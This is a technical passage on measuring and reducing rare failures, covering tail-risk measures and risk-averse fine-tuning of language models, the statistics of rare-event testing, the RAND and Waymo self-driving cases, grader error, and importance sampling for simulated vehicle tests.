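CVaR increases the weight of the very worst runs by a factor of 1/α, and worst-of-k increases it by a factor of at most k, so worst-of-20 has the same 20-fold limit as CVaR at 5%. A one-in-a-million failure dominates CVaR only if α is close to one in a million, but a test of 1,000 runs contains just one run from the worst 0.1%. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) also describes how the events that determine CVaR are the ones testers observe least often.

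Entropic risk, a related measure, has no cut-off and gives bad outcomes exponentially more weight. For scores, the risk-adjusted value is:

−(1/τ) × ln(average of exp(−τ × S))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a larger τ means more aversion to risk. Suppose the one-in-a-million failure scores 0 and every other run scores 1. With τ at 10, the failure lowers the risk-adjusted value by about 0.002, roughly 2,200 times its effect on the mean. But if the failure doesn't occur during the test, the estimate is 1.

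All these measures also depend on accurate scores. If a reward model wrongly gives a catastrophic answer a high score, that answer counts among the best runs, and CVaR leaves it out. The same happens with sycophantic answers that raters like.

Reward scores have no common zero across prompts, so the worst 5% of scores pooled across prompts may include harmless answers to prompts on which the reward model scores every answer low.

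### Training on the worst answers

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, trained models on their lowest-scoring answers. Their method starts with ordinary reinforcement learning on whole batches of answers, then gradually discards the better answers until only a chosen worst fraction remains. They tested it mainly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and to continue Wikipedia comments and general web text without toxicity. The method narrowed training to the worst 40% of answers for the reviews and the worst 20% for the comments.

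On the most negative review openings, the average sentiment score was −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary training. Scores also improved on the most toxic openings among the comments and the web text. Average performance did not fall, and on the web text the mean score over all prompts rose from 4.29 to 4.58. However, the generated text was slightly less fluent. On the reviews, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

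The worst 40% of outcomes is close to ordinary performance, so these results are weak evidence about rare failures. Chaudhary and colleagues also used the same scoring models for training and evaluation, which is risky because those models can be wrong. In one of their examples, a review opened by calling the film awful and its plot stupid. The risk-averse model continued it by saying that the acting was fantastic and that the reviewer would watch the film over and over, and the sentiment model gave this contradictory text a good score.

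This kind of training uses a fixed tail level, α. Liu and colleagues instead trained a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can ask for more or less caution. It performed about as well as separate models trained for each level.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, applied CVaR and entropic risk directly to preferences. Their method pits a model's answers against an opponent's. Ordinary training of this kind maximises the average probability of winning, whereas theirs gives more weight to the opponent's answers that are hardest to beat. They trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, using CVaR at 25% and 12.5% and entropic risk with τ at 5 and 10.

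Horwitz and colleagues counted a win for a model only if a language model preferred its answer and a separate cost model rated that answer safer. On the worst 12.5% of randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive model won 37.1% of the time, against 27.1% for the comparable model trained on the average. They found no statistically significant loss in the ordinary preference win rate.

The evidence for an improvement in the tail is fairly weak. The test used 100 prompts, so the worst 12.5% was only 12 or 13 of them, and the reported spreads were 9.5 and 12.3 points. Some risk-sensitive versions did worse than the ordinary model on prompts with known safety problems. Training on a more extreme tail did not help either. The model trained with CVaR at 12.5% had a win rate of 30.8% on the worst 12.5% of random prompts, while the one trained at 25% had a win rate of 36.8%.

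Their evaluation also averages the results for each prompt before it selects the worst prompts. It therefore finds prompts that a model generally handles badly, but can miss a rare bad answer to a prompt that the model usually handles well. In the table of five prompts, it would select prompt E, which averages 45, and miss the disastrous answer to prompt B, which averages 65.

### Lowering the probability of bad answers

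In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) aimed to reduce a threshold probability instead. They point out that ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model happens to produce it, so as training makes bad answers rarer, the model has fewer chances to unlearn them. Training on CVaR has a similar problem if it draws answers from the model itself, because it discards most of them.

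The RePULSe method trains a second language model to produce answers that are low-scoring but still fairly likely under the main model. RePULSe then lowers the main model's probability of giving those answers, while ordinary reinforcement learning keeps the average reward up.

The first test of RePULSe used a single prompt and outputs of at most two tokens, so the total probability of a bad output could be calculated exactly. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly and then stalled. RePULSe reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward.

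The larger experiments used 20,000 training prompts and two small models, SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B. An answer counted as bad if its reward was near the bottom of the model's scale, below −5 for SmolLM or −7 for Llama. At the same average return (reward minus the KL penalty), RePULSe generally produced fewer bad answers than the other methods, although for SmolLM this advantage appeared only where bad answers were already relatively rare. RePULSe needs about twice as much computation per update, so Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many updates as the other methods.

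Of the training results, this one is the most relevant to rare failures, but the failures were still fairly common. Each trained SmolLM model gave 50,000 test answers, too few to detect a one-in-a-million event reliably. Zhao and colleagues also expect the method to be harder to use on a model that already rarely gives bad answers, because the second model then has little to learn from.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) trains a model so that, at every level of harm rather than at a single threshold, the chance of exceeding that level is no higher than for a reference model. The paper reports that this model has fewer safety violations than one trained to limit only average harm, and that its helpfulness is competitive.

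### Filtering answers after training

A developer can also limit tail risk without retraining the model. In Chen and colleagues' method, the model keeps generating answers to a prompt until an automatic scorer rates one below a toxicity cut-off. If no answer qualifies, the system can decline to respond.

The method chooses the cut-off using a sample of prompts whose answers people have rated. For each possible cut-off, it estimates the CVaR of the human ratings, adds a margin for statistical error and checks the result against a target. It then picks the loosest cut-off that meets the target, provided all stricter ones do too. With enough data, the true CVaR stays within the target with a chosen confidence, even if the automatic scores often differ from the human ratings.

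Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 prompts from a toxicity dataset, with answers from Llama 2 7B. They controlled CVaR for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% at 95% confidence, and the measured CVaR on held-out prompts stayed within the target. They counted the extra answers needed per prompt but did not measure any loss of quality. More extra answers were needed when the target was stricter or when the automatic scorer agreed less with the ratings that stood in for human ones. Those ratings came from a standard toxicity model, and the automatic scorer was a deliberately biased version of that model.

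The guarantee applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the sample. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), which combines a similar guarantee with training, makes the comparable assumption that the losses are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new kind of user or a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round safety training) could violate this assumption. Even when it holds, a limit on the average of the worst 10% still permits a one-in-a-million disaster.

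### Which measure to use

Worst-of-k is useful for checking whether a model handles the same prompt consistently. VaR suits a promise about most answers, such as "95% of answers score at least 60", when it matters little how bad the remaining 5% are.

CVaR and entropic risk suit fairly common harms that vary in degree, such as rudeness, if the scoring is reliable. They are also practical training objectives because any improvement in a bad answer counts, whereas with a threshold an improvement counts only if the answer crosses it. In limited tests, Zhao and colleagues got worse results training the second model to find answers below a fixed threshold than using exponential weights. They suspect the threshold gave the model too little to learn from.

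A threshold probability is the best choice for measuring catastrophes. The grader only has to decide whether an outcome is catastrophic, without assigning a point value to a hospital's records. Ordinary runs also can't dilute the result. Model B's failure probability is 100 times model A's, but the failures account for a difference of at most 0.2 points between the two models' CVaR at 5%. The probability also converts directly into an expected number of catastrophes for models that answer billions of queries a day, the setting that *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* considers.

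With a single threshold, losing one patient's records counts the same as losing a million patients' records. A developer can instead set several thresholds, with a lower maximum probability for each more severe outcome. These probabilities are still hard to estimate, because a small test will usually contain no catastrophe.

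## How many ordinary tests it takes to see a rare failure

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to run the system on ordinary inputs and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. This method, plain sampling, requires no theory of why the system fails, and its estimate is correct on average, but it takes many runs when failures are rare. For a failure that happens once in a million runs, a developer needs about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 100 million to measure its frequency to within 10%.

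### The error of a simple count

Suppose that a developer makes n independent runs, each with failure probability p. The expected number of failures is np, and the standard deviation of the count is the square root of np(1 − p). When p is small, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, so the standard deviation is about √(np). Dividing this by the expected count gives the relative error:

relative error ≈ √(np) / np = 1 / √(np)

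The relative error therefore depends only on the expected number of failures. With 100 expected failures, the error is 10%, whether getting them takes 10,000 runs or 100 million. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

The 10% here is one standard error. A 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10% requires about 384 failures, which would take about 384 million runs if one run in a million fails. ChatGPT's users send that many messages in roughly three hours.

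Counting failures still takes far fewer tests than detecting their effect on a preference score. In the earlier example of models A and B, detecting the effect of B's extra failures on its win rate took about 100 million comparisons. A developer who runs each model 100,000 times and counts failures should see about ten from B and probably none from A.

The formula assumes a fresh prompt for every run. In the concentrated system described earlier, where one prompt in a million always fails, running 10,000 prompts 100 times each reveals no more than running each one once. For a fixed number of runs, using each prompt only once gives the best estimate of the overall failure rate.

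### When a test finds no failures

Many tests for rare failures end with a count of zero. The estimated failure rate is then zero and so is its standard error, which is plainly too optimistic. An upper bound is more useful. The chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million runs.

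| Failure probability | Clean runs for a 95% upper bound at this level | Runs for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

If n tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.7/n at 50% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. A single failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n. The same arithmetic limits how rare a failure any simulation of deployment, including OpenAI's, can reliably detect.

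The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. This does not make it 95% probable that a particular system is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what was known about the system before the test.

A system's true failure rate also has to be far below the bound for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is one in a million, the system has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million runs without a failure. For a 95% chance, the true rate must be about one in 58 million.

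### The mileage problem for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Its benchmark was human driving in the United States in 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The report converted miles into years using a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would cover 21.9 million miles a year.

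They first asked how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the answer is 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles, which would take the fleet 12.5 years.

Cars that drive this far will probably have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock next calculated how far cars must drive to measure the death rate to within 20%. That precision, at 95% confidence, requires about 96 deaths, from (1.96/0.2)². At the human death rate, cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths, which would take 400 years.

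The third calculation concerned cars that really are 20% safer than human drivers, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance needed to show this is:

miles = a × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (h − a)]²

Here h is the human death rate per mile and a is the rate for the self-driving cars. The 1.645 sets the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The result is about 11 billion miles, or 518 years. Over that distance the cars would cause about 99 deaths and human drivers about 124, and the test has to distinguish these two totals. Without the 0.842 the distance falls to 5 billion miles, but the test then has only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement.

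The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for all three benchmarks.

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, rate at most the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Smaller improvements are much harder to demonstrate, because the miles needed are inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the two rates. Showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 with no deaths. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate up to about 200 times the human one.

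Kalra and Paddock considered even these figures optimistic, because the calculation treats the human death rate as known and fixed, when it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The calculation also treats deaths as independent, although one crash can kill several people. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, and recommended adding simulation, scenario tests, accelerated testing and pilot studies. They expected some uncertainty to remain even then.

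European Union rules for approving fully automated vehicles include an indicative safety criterion of 10^−7 deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. The criterion appears in a footnote to Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 and is based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the regulation but did not change this criterion.

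Test vehicles would have to drive 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate the EU target, which would take Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet 34 years. At 25 miles per hour, the target equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the 2013 US rate for human drivers.

### Waymo's crash record and the school bus recall

Ten years after the RAND report, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, has driven about as far as the report's shortest estimate for deaths. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, it reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58) and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury (about 180 instead of 1,020).

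Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that US regulators require, and it publishes the data. The differences are far too large to be due to chance. But for deaths alone, Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference. At the 2013 US death rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in roughly three deaths, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing, at 95% confidence, that the cars' death rate was no higher.

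During the same period, Waymo's cars developed a fault around school buses. US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), some cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early.

The cause was an existing feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The fault appeared only with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. When a car was waiting for a school bus, its software could then classify it as blocking the bus. Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on September 22. The company found the cause in October and updated all affected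 cars between November 5 and 17. The recall in December covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

The fault caused no collisions, so it did not affect Waymo's crash statistics. Even if it had caused one, the crash would have been a single event in a record that combines many software releases. Waymo notes that separating the data by release would leave fewer miles in each group, making differences harder to detect. It judges whether each new release is safe enough by other means, including simulation and a formal safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe).

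The record also averages over situations. A car covers many miles between one stopped school bus and the next, so a fault can be very rare per mile but common per encounter. The published citations alone do not give a rate per encounter, because that also requires the number of stopped buses the cars met. Checking a repair also takes many encounters, since 300 correct stops in a row would still be compatible with a failure in 1% of encounters.

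The evidence on whether the repair worked is mixed. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote to the district about software updates on November 5. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 and found that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replies that it has had no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*), but violations can go uncited, as the first known incident did.

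### When the grader makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the tester recognises every failure and never mistakes an acceptable run for a failure. An AI developer who needs millions of runs will normally have to use an automatic grader, and even a very accurate grader can make more errors than there are failures.

Suppose true failures occur once in a million runs and the grader wrongly flags one acceptable run in 10,000. In 100 million runs there will be about 100 real failures and 10,000 false alarms. Even if the grader catches every real failure, only about one flag in 100 will be correct. A developer who counts every flag as a failure will estimate a failure rate of about one in 10,000, roughly 100 times too high. More runs will reduce the random error in this estimate but won't remove the bias caused by false alarms.

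Human review of the flags can remove most of the false alarms. At two minutes each, reviewing 10,100 flags takes about 340 hours, which is feasible for a serious test. But if the reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, about 100 will remain, and only about half of the confirmed failures will be real. A second review of the confirmed cases would take little time, since there are only about 200.

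Reviewing flagged outputs doesn't find the failures the grader misses. If the grader catches half of all failures, the measured rate will be half the true one, and the rule of three's upper bound becomes 6/n instead of 3/n. A developer who knows the grader's recall (the share of real failures it catches) can correct for this.

Recall is very hard to measure on ordinary runs, however. If the grader misses 50 of the 100 failures, a reviewer would have to read about 6 million of the almost 100 million unflagged runs for a 95% chance of finding even one. Developers can instead test the grader on known failures, but this measures recall only for failures like those. If the grader misses every failure of some kind, the test will count none of them, however many runs it includes.

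*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared an automatic grader, the language model GPT-4o-mini, with one author's judgments of 200 answers to potentially harmful requests. The author judged 96 of the answers to be failures. The grader flagged 76.0% of these, and 81.1% of all the answers it flagged were ones the author also judged to be failures.

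The second figure depends heavily on how common failures are in the sample. The grader's results imply that it wrongly flagged 17 of the 104 acceptable answers, about 16%. If its error rates stayed the same and only one run in a million were a real failure, only about one flag in 215,000 would be correct. A grader would probably raise fewer false alarms on everyday conversations than on these difficult cases, but it would need to raise vastly fewer. High accuracy on a balanced test set is therefore weak evidence that a grader can measure a rare failure.

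### Using prior evidence to reduce testing

Engineers who build safety-critical software faced the limits of testing long before self-driving cars. In 1993 Butler and Finelli argued that testing could not establish the extremely low failure rates expected of life-critical software, and Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. By the rule of three, showing that software fails less than once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

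*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system safety mailing list, responds to Kalra and Paddock's analysis by arguing that nobody starts from complete ignorance, because no company would develop a car without taking many precautions first. Its author and colleagues reworked the problem to ask how much test driving adds to the confidence that people already have in a car.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Zhao and colleagues have applied to self-driving cars, is one way to do this calculation. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could justify that much detail. The conservative version requires only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10 million", and then assumes the least favourable prior distribution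 that fits it.

Let g be the failure rate that the engineers believe they have achieved, c their initial confidence in this, and L a higher rate that they need to rule out. When the test finds no failures, the least favourable prior puts all of c exactly at g and all the remaining probability just above L. A rate just above L is unacceptable, but a clean test provides less evidence against it than against any higher rate. After n clean runs, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than L is at least:

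c(1 − g)^n / [c(1 − g)^n + (1 − c)(1 − L)^n]

The next table shows how many clean runs it takes to be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most one in a million, when g is one in 10 million.

| Initial confidence in one in 10 million | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | none |

Strong prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing considerably, but an initial confidence of 50% does not reduce it below the 3 million runs from the rule of three. (Of the two 95% figures, only the Bayesian one is a probability that the system is good enough.) In the last row, the confidence comes entirely from the prior evidence. The message on the mailing list also acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence beforehand.

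The result is only as reliable as the initial confidence. Suppose engineers claim an initial confidence of 90% when the evidence justifies only 50%. After 830,000 clean runs, they will report 95% confidence, but the same formula gives 68% when it starts from 50%. Engineers cannot detect the mistake from the clean runs, because a system that fails once in a million runs has a 44% chance of passing the test.

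The method also relies on the assumptions behind plain sampling: independent runs, test conditions that match real use, a grader that catches the failures and a system that doesn't change. The last assumption matters when the prior evidence is an earlier version's good record. Waymo's feature for giving way to priority vehicles didn't have this fault before August 2025, when a change to another part of the software introduced it. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, later work by the same group tries to account for changes in the car or its use.

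For AI models, a developer would have to justify a number such as 90% from design, training and earlier tests. This is harder than for a component with failure modes that engineers understand well. A long record of similar releases whose predicted failure rates matched the observed ones would be good evidence for the number.

### Repeating the most doubtful prompts

A developer can also choose how to divide the available runs among prompts. Using a new prompt for each run is best for estimating the overall failure rate, but finding the vulnerable prompts requires repeating prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater studied which prompts to repeat, using 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They sampled answers to the same prompts many times, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* did.

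Researchers first drew five answers to each prompt, then 150 new ones in a separate run. For Qwen, the share of unsafe answers rose only from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate of unsafe answers but missed most of the prompts that could produce one.

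Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen had passed all five tries, 790 produced a failure in the larger run. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier to predict which ones, using the wording and meaning of the prompts and the results of the first five answers. It ranked each prompt without seeing any results for that prompt or for others with the same intent. The top 10% of the ranking contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, whereas a random 10% of prompts would contain about 10%. For Qwen, choosing the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed worked almost as well.

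This helps find more failures with the same budget, but a low rank is little assurance of safety, since about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top 10%. The failure rate among the selected prompts also cannot be used as an estimate of the rate across all prompts, because riskier prompts are more likely to be selected.

Grader errors also matter, because one false alarm in 150 answers is enough to mark a prompt as a hidden failure. If the grader wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 1,000 at random, 14% of safe prompts would appear to fail, close to the 16% of Qwen's prompts that did. Broadwater and Broadwater acknowledge that grading errors can affect both the classifier's training data and its test data.

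The failures the search found are also much more common than those that plain sampling tends to miss. A prompt that fails in 2% of tries has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150, but one that fails once in 10,000 tries has only a 1.5% chance. A prompt that fails once in a million tries would need about 3 million answers to reach the same 95% chance, which is 20,000 times the 150 that each prompt received. Choosing prompts by rank made the search only about two to two and a half times as productive as choosing at random.

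## Importance sampling and its use in testing self-driving cars

Plain sampling is slow because almost every run is uneventful. In importance sampling, the tester draws situations from an altered distribution, called the proposal distribution, that makes failures common. To correct for this, the tester multiplies each failure by an importance weight, which is the situation's original probability divided by its probability under the proposal.

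Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in one drive out of 1,000, and a simulator makes this happen in half of its drives. Each failure in a drive with a pedestrian then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the tester simulates 1,000 drives and the car hits the pedestrian in 5 of them, the estimated failure probability is 5 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 100,000. The simulator makes drives without a pedestrian about half as common as they really are, so a failure in one of them would have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. That is about 1,000 times the weight of a collision with a pedestrian.

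### The reweighting identity

Let f(x) be the original probability of a situation x, and g(x) its probability under the proposal. Let I(x) be 1 if the system fails in that situation and 0 if it does not. The importance weight is w(x) = f(x)/g(x). Multiplying and dividing by g(x) leaves the failure probability p unchanged:

p = sum of f(x) × I(x) = sum of g(x) × w(x) × I(x)

The last expression is the average of w(x) × I(x) over draws from the proposal, so the tester makes n draws from g and calculates:

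estimate = (1/n) × sum over the draws of w(x) × I(x)

Each term has an expected value of p, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average p over many repetitions of the whole test. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) derives this result on the one condition that the proposal gives some probability to every situation that can occur and lead to a failure. For continuous quantities such as speed, f and g are densities and the sums become integrals.

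An unbiased estimate can still be useless if it varies too much from one test to the next. The variance of a single term is:

variance = (average of w(x)² × I(x) over draws from g) − p²

The relative error of the estimate is the square root of this variance, divided by p√n. It is small when failures are common under the proposal and their weights are similar.

The ideal proposal is the original distribution restricted to failures:

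ideal g(x) = f(x) × I(x) / p

Every draw from this distribution is a failure with a weight of exactly p, so the variance is zero and a single run gives the right answer. But testers can't use it directly, because the formula contains p, the number the test is meant to find, and because they would need to know in advance which situations lead to failure. Instead, they look for a proposal distribution that is close to it.

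### An event five standard deviations out

A standard normal variable follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a value above 5 counts as a failure. The probability of a failure is then 2.87 in 10 million. Plain sampling with 10,000 draws produces 0.003 failures on average, so there will almost certainly be none in the sample.

Suppose the tester instead draws from a bell curve centred at 5. About half of the draws are failures, and a draw at x has weight exp(12.5 − 5x). With 10,000 draws, the relative error is about 2.4%. Plain sampling would need about 6 billion draws to match it.

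The roughly 5,000 failures in this test do not all count equally. A draw of exactly 5 has a weight of about 3.7 in a million, nearly 150 times the weight of a draw of 6. The effective sample size expresses how much information is left after such differences:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of draws if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. For the 5,000 failures it is about 1,500. Testers have to calculate it from the failures alone. Over all 10,000 draws it would be only a handful, because the largest weights belong to draws between about 1 and 2, which are not failures and so don't affect the estimate.

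### Choosing a proposal with the cross-entropy method

In this example it is obvious where to centre the proposal. For a car in traffic it usually isn't, and testers often search for a proposal with the cross-entropy method. They first pick a family of distributions, such as bell curves with an adjustable mean. The method then looks for the member of that family with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal proposal. Ordinary draws contain almost no failures to learn from, so it approaches the failures in rounds:

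1. Draw a batch from the current proposal.
2. Keep the most dangerous tenth of the batch, or all the real failures if they make up more than a tenth.
3. Weight these draws by f(x)/g(x) and fit the next proposal to them.
4. Repeat until the kept draws are real failures and the proposal settles down.

Fitting a bell curve with a fixed width means setting its new mean to the weighted average of the kept draws. The table shows the search for values above 5, assuming very large batches.

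| Round | Mean of the proposal | Kept draws exceed | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 5 | 5.19 |

Four rounds are enough to find a proposal about as good as the one centred at 5. The method needs a measure of danger that also ranks harmless runs, such as how close a car came to a collision. If the tester records only "crash" or "no crash", the method has no way to rank the runs in the first batch.

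### Failures that the proposal misses

If values below −5 also count as failures, the true probability doubles to 5.73 in 10 million. The proposal centred at 5 still meets the condition for an unbiased estimate, because a bell curve gives every value some probability. But the chance that a draw falls below −5 is less than one in 10^23, so in practice every test will contain only failures above 5, and the estimate will be 2.87 in 10 million, half the true figure.

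The diagnostics don't reveal the problem because the tester calculates them from the draws, which look exactly as they did before. The calculated relative error is still 2.4%, and the effective sample size is still about 1,500. Repeating the test with new random numbers gives the same wrong answer. The true standard deviation of the estimate is about 3 billion times the probability being measured. Nearly all of that comes from draws below −5, each with a weight of at least 10^16. A single such draw would push the estimate above a trillion, even though a probability can't exceed 1. The method is unbiased only because these impossible estimates, averaged over an astronomical number of tests, make up for the missing half.

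Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. As failures become rarer, the true relative error of such a one-sided proposal grows exponentially, while the error the tester measures very probably grows much more slowly. Owen (2018) warns in the lectures *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce infinite variance.

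A tester who knows about both kinds of failure can draw half of the values from a bell curve centred at 5 and half from one centred at −5, which brings the true relative error back to 2.4%. Without that knowledge, a tester can still take some of the draws from the original distribution, which is called defensive importance sampling. If 10% of the draws come from the standard normal curve, no weight can exceed 10, so the absurd estimates disappear. However, a value below −5 will still turn up only once in about 35 million draws, so a test with 10,000 draws will almost certainly give half the true probability.

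### Simulated cars that cut in

To apply importance sampling to self-driving cars, a tester has to know the original distribution of traffic situations and be able to change it, but can treat the car's software as a black box (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*). Researchers usually estimate this distribution from naturalistic driving data, recordings of people driving as they normally do.

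Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when another vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car. They used data from Ann Arbor, Michigan, where 98 cars with cameras and other sensors had recorded about 400,000 lane changes. They fitted their model to the roughly 174,000 lane changes in which the gap between the two vehicles was closing.

Zhao and colleagues randomised three quantities at the moment when the other vehicle crossed the lane marking: its speed, the gap between the vehicles, and the time to collision if neither changed speed. Their proposal distribution did not change the distribution of speeds, but made short gaps and short times to collision more common. They tuned it with the cross-entropy method, separately for low, medium and high speeds. They tested a simple model of a car with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking, and based the braking on tests of a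 2011 Volvo.

They report that the method was 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than naturalistic driving. This figure compares miles and combines two reductions. To estimate how often the other vehicle came dangerously close, with a 20% margin at 80% confidence, plain sampling needed about 5,900 simulated lane changes and importance sampling needed 364, a factor of 16. The other factor of about 170 came from simulating only the lane changes, since a real driver covers 7.64 miles between such lane changes.

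The 364 runs also leave out the search for the proposal, which took ten rounds of 100 lane changes. Including those 1,000 runs reduces the saving for these near misses to a factor of four at most. The method helps more with rarer events than these, which happened in about 0.7% of lane changes, judging by the number of plain runs. For crashes, Zhao and colleagues estimated that the test would take 4,020 miles with importance sampling and 47 million miles of ordinary driving.

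### Testing a complete driving system

Three quantities can describe a cut-in, but describing several minutes of traffic takes many more. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes tests of complete driving systems, including one that steered from rendered camera images, on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California with five other vehicles. The researchers randomised the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, along with 404 weights in the neural network that drove the other five. They had trained this network to imitate drivers in US government recordings of the same highway, so changing its weights produced different but fairly human driving styles. In all, the problem had about 500 dimensions.

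O'Kelly and colleagues defined failure as a time to collision below a fixed threshold of a fraction of a second. They built the proposal distribution with the cross-entropy method but allowed only small changes to the network's weights, partly to keep the driving realistic and partly because larger changes made the importance weights numerically unstable. The resulting traffic boxed in the car under test, and the vehicles behind it drove about 20% faster.

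The proposal distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling in the same simulator. The paper also reports that testing was faster than real-world driving by a factor of 10 to 300 times the number of processors, but most of that speed-up comes from running many simulations at once, faster than real time. For the system without a camera, the search for the proposal distribution took 500,000 simulations, five times as many as the final estimate.

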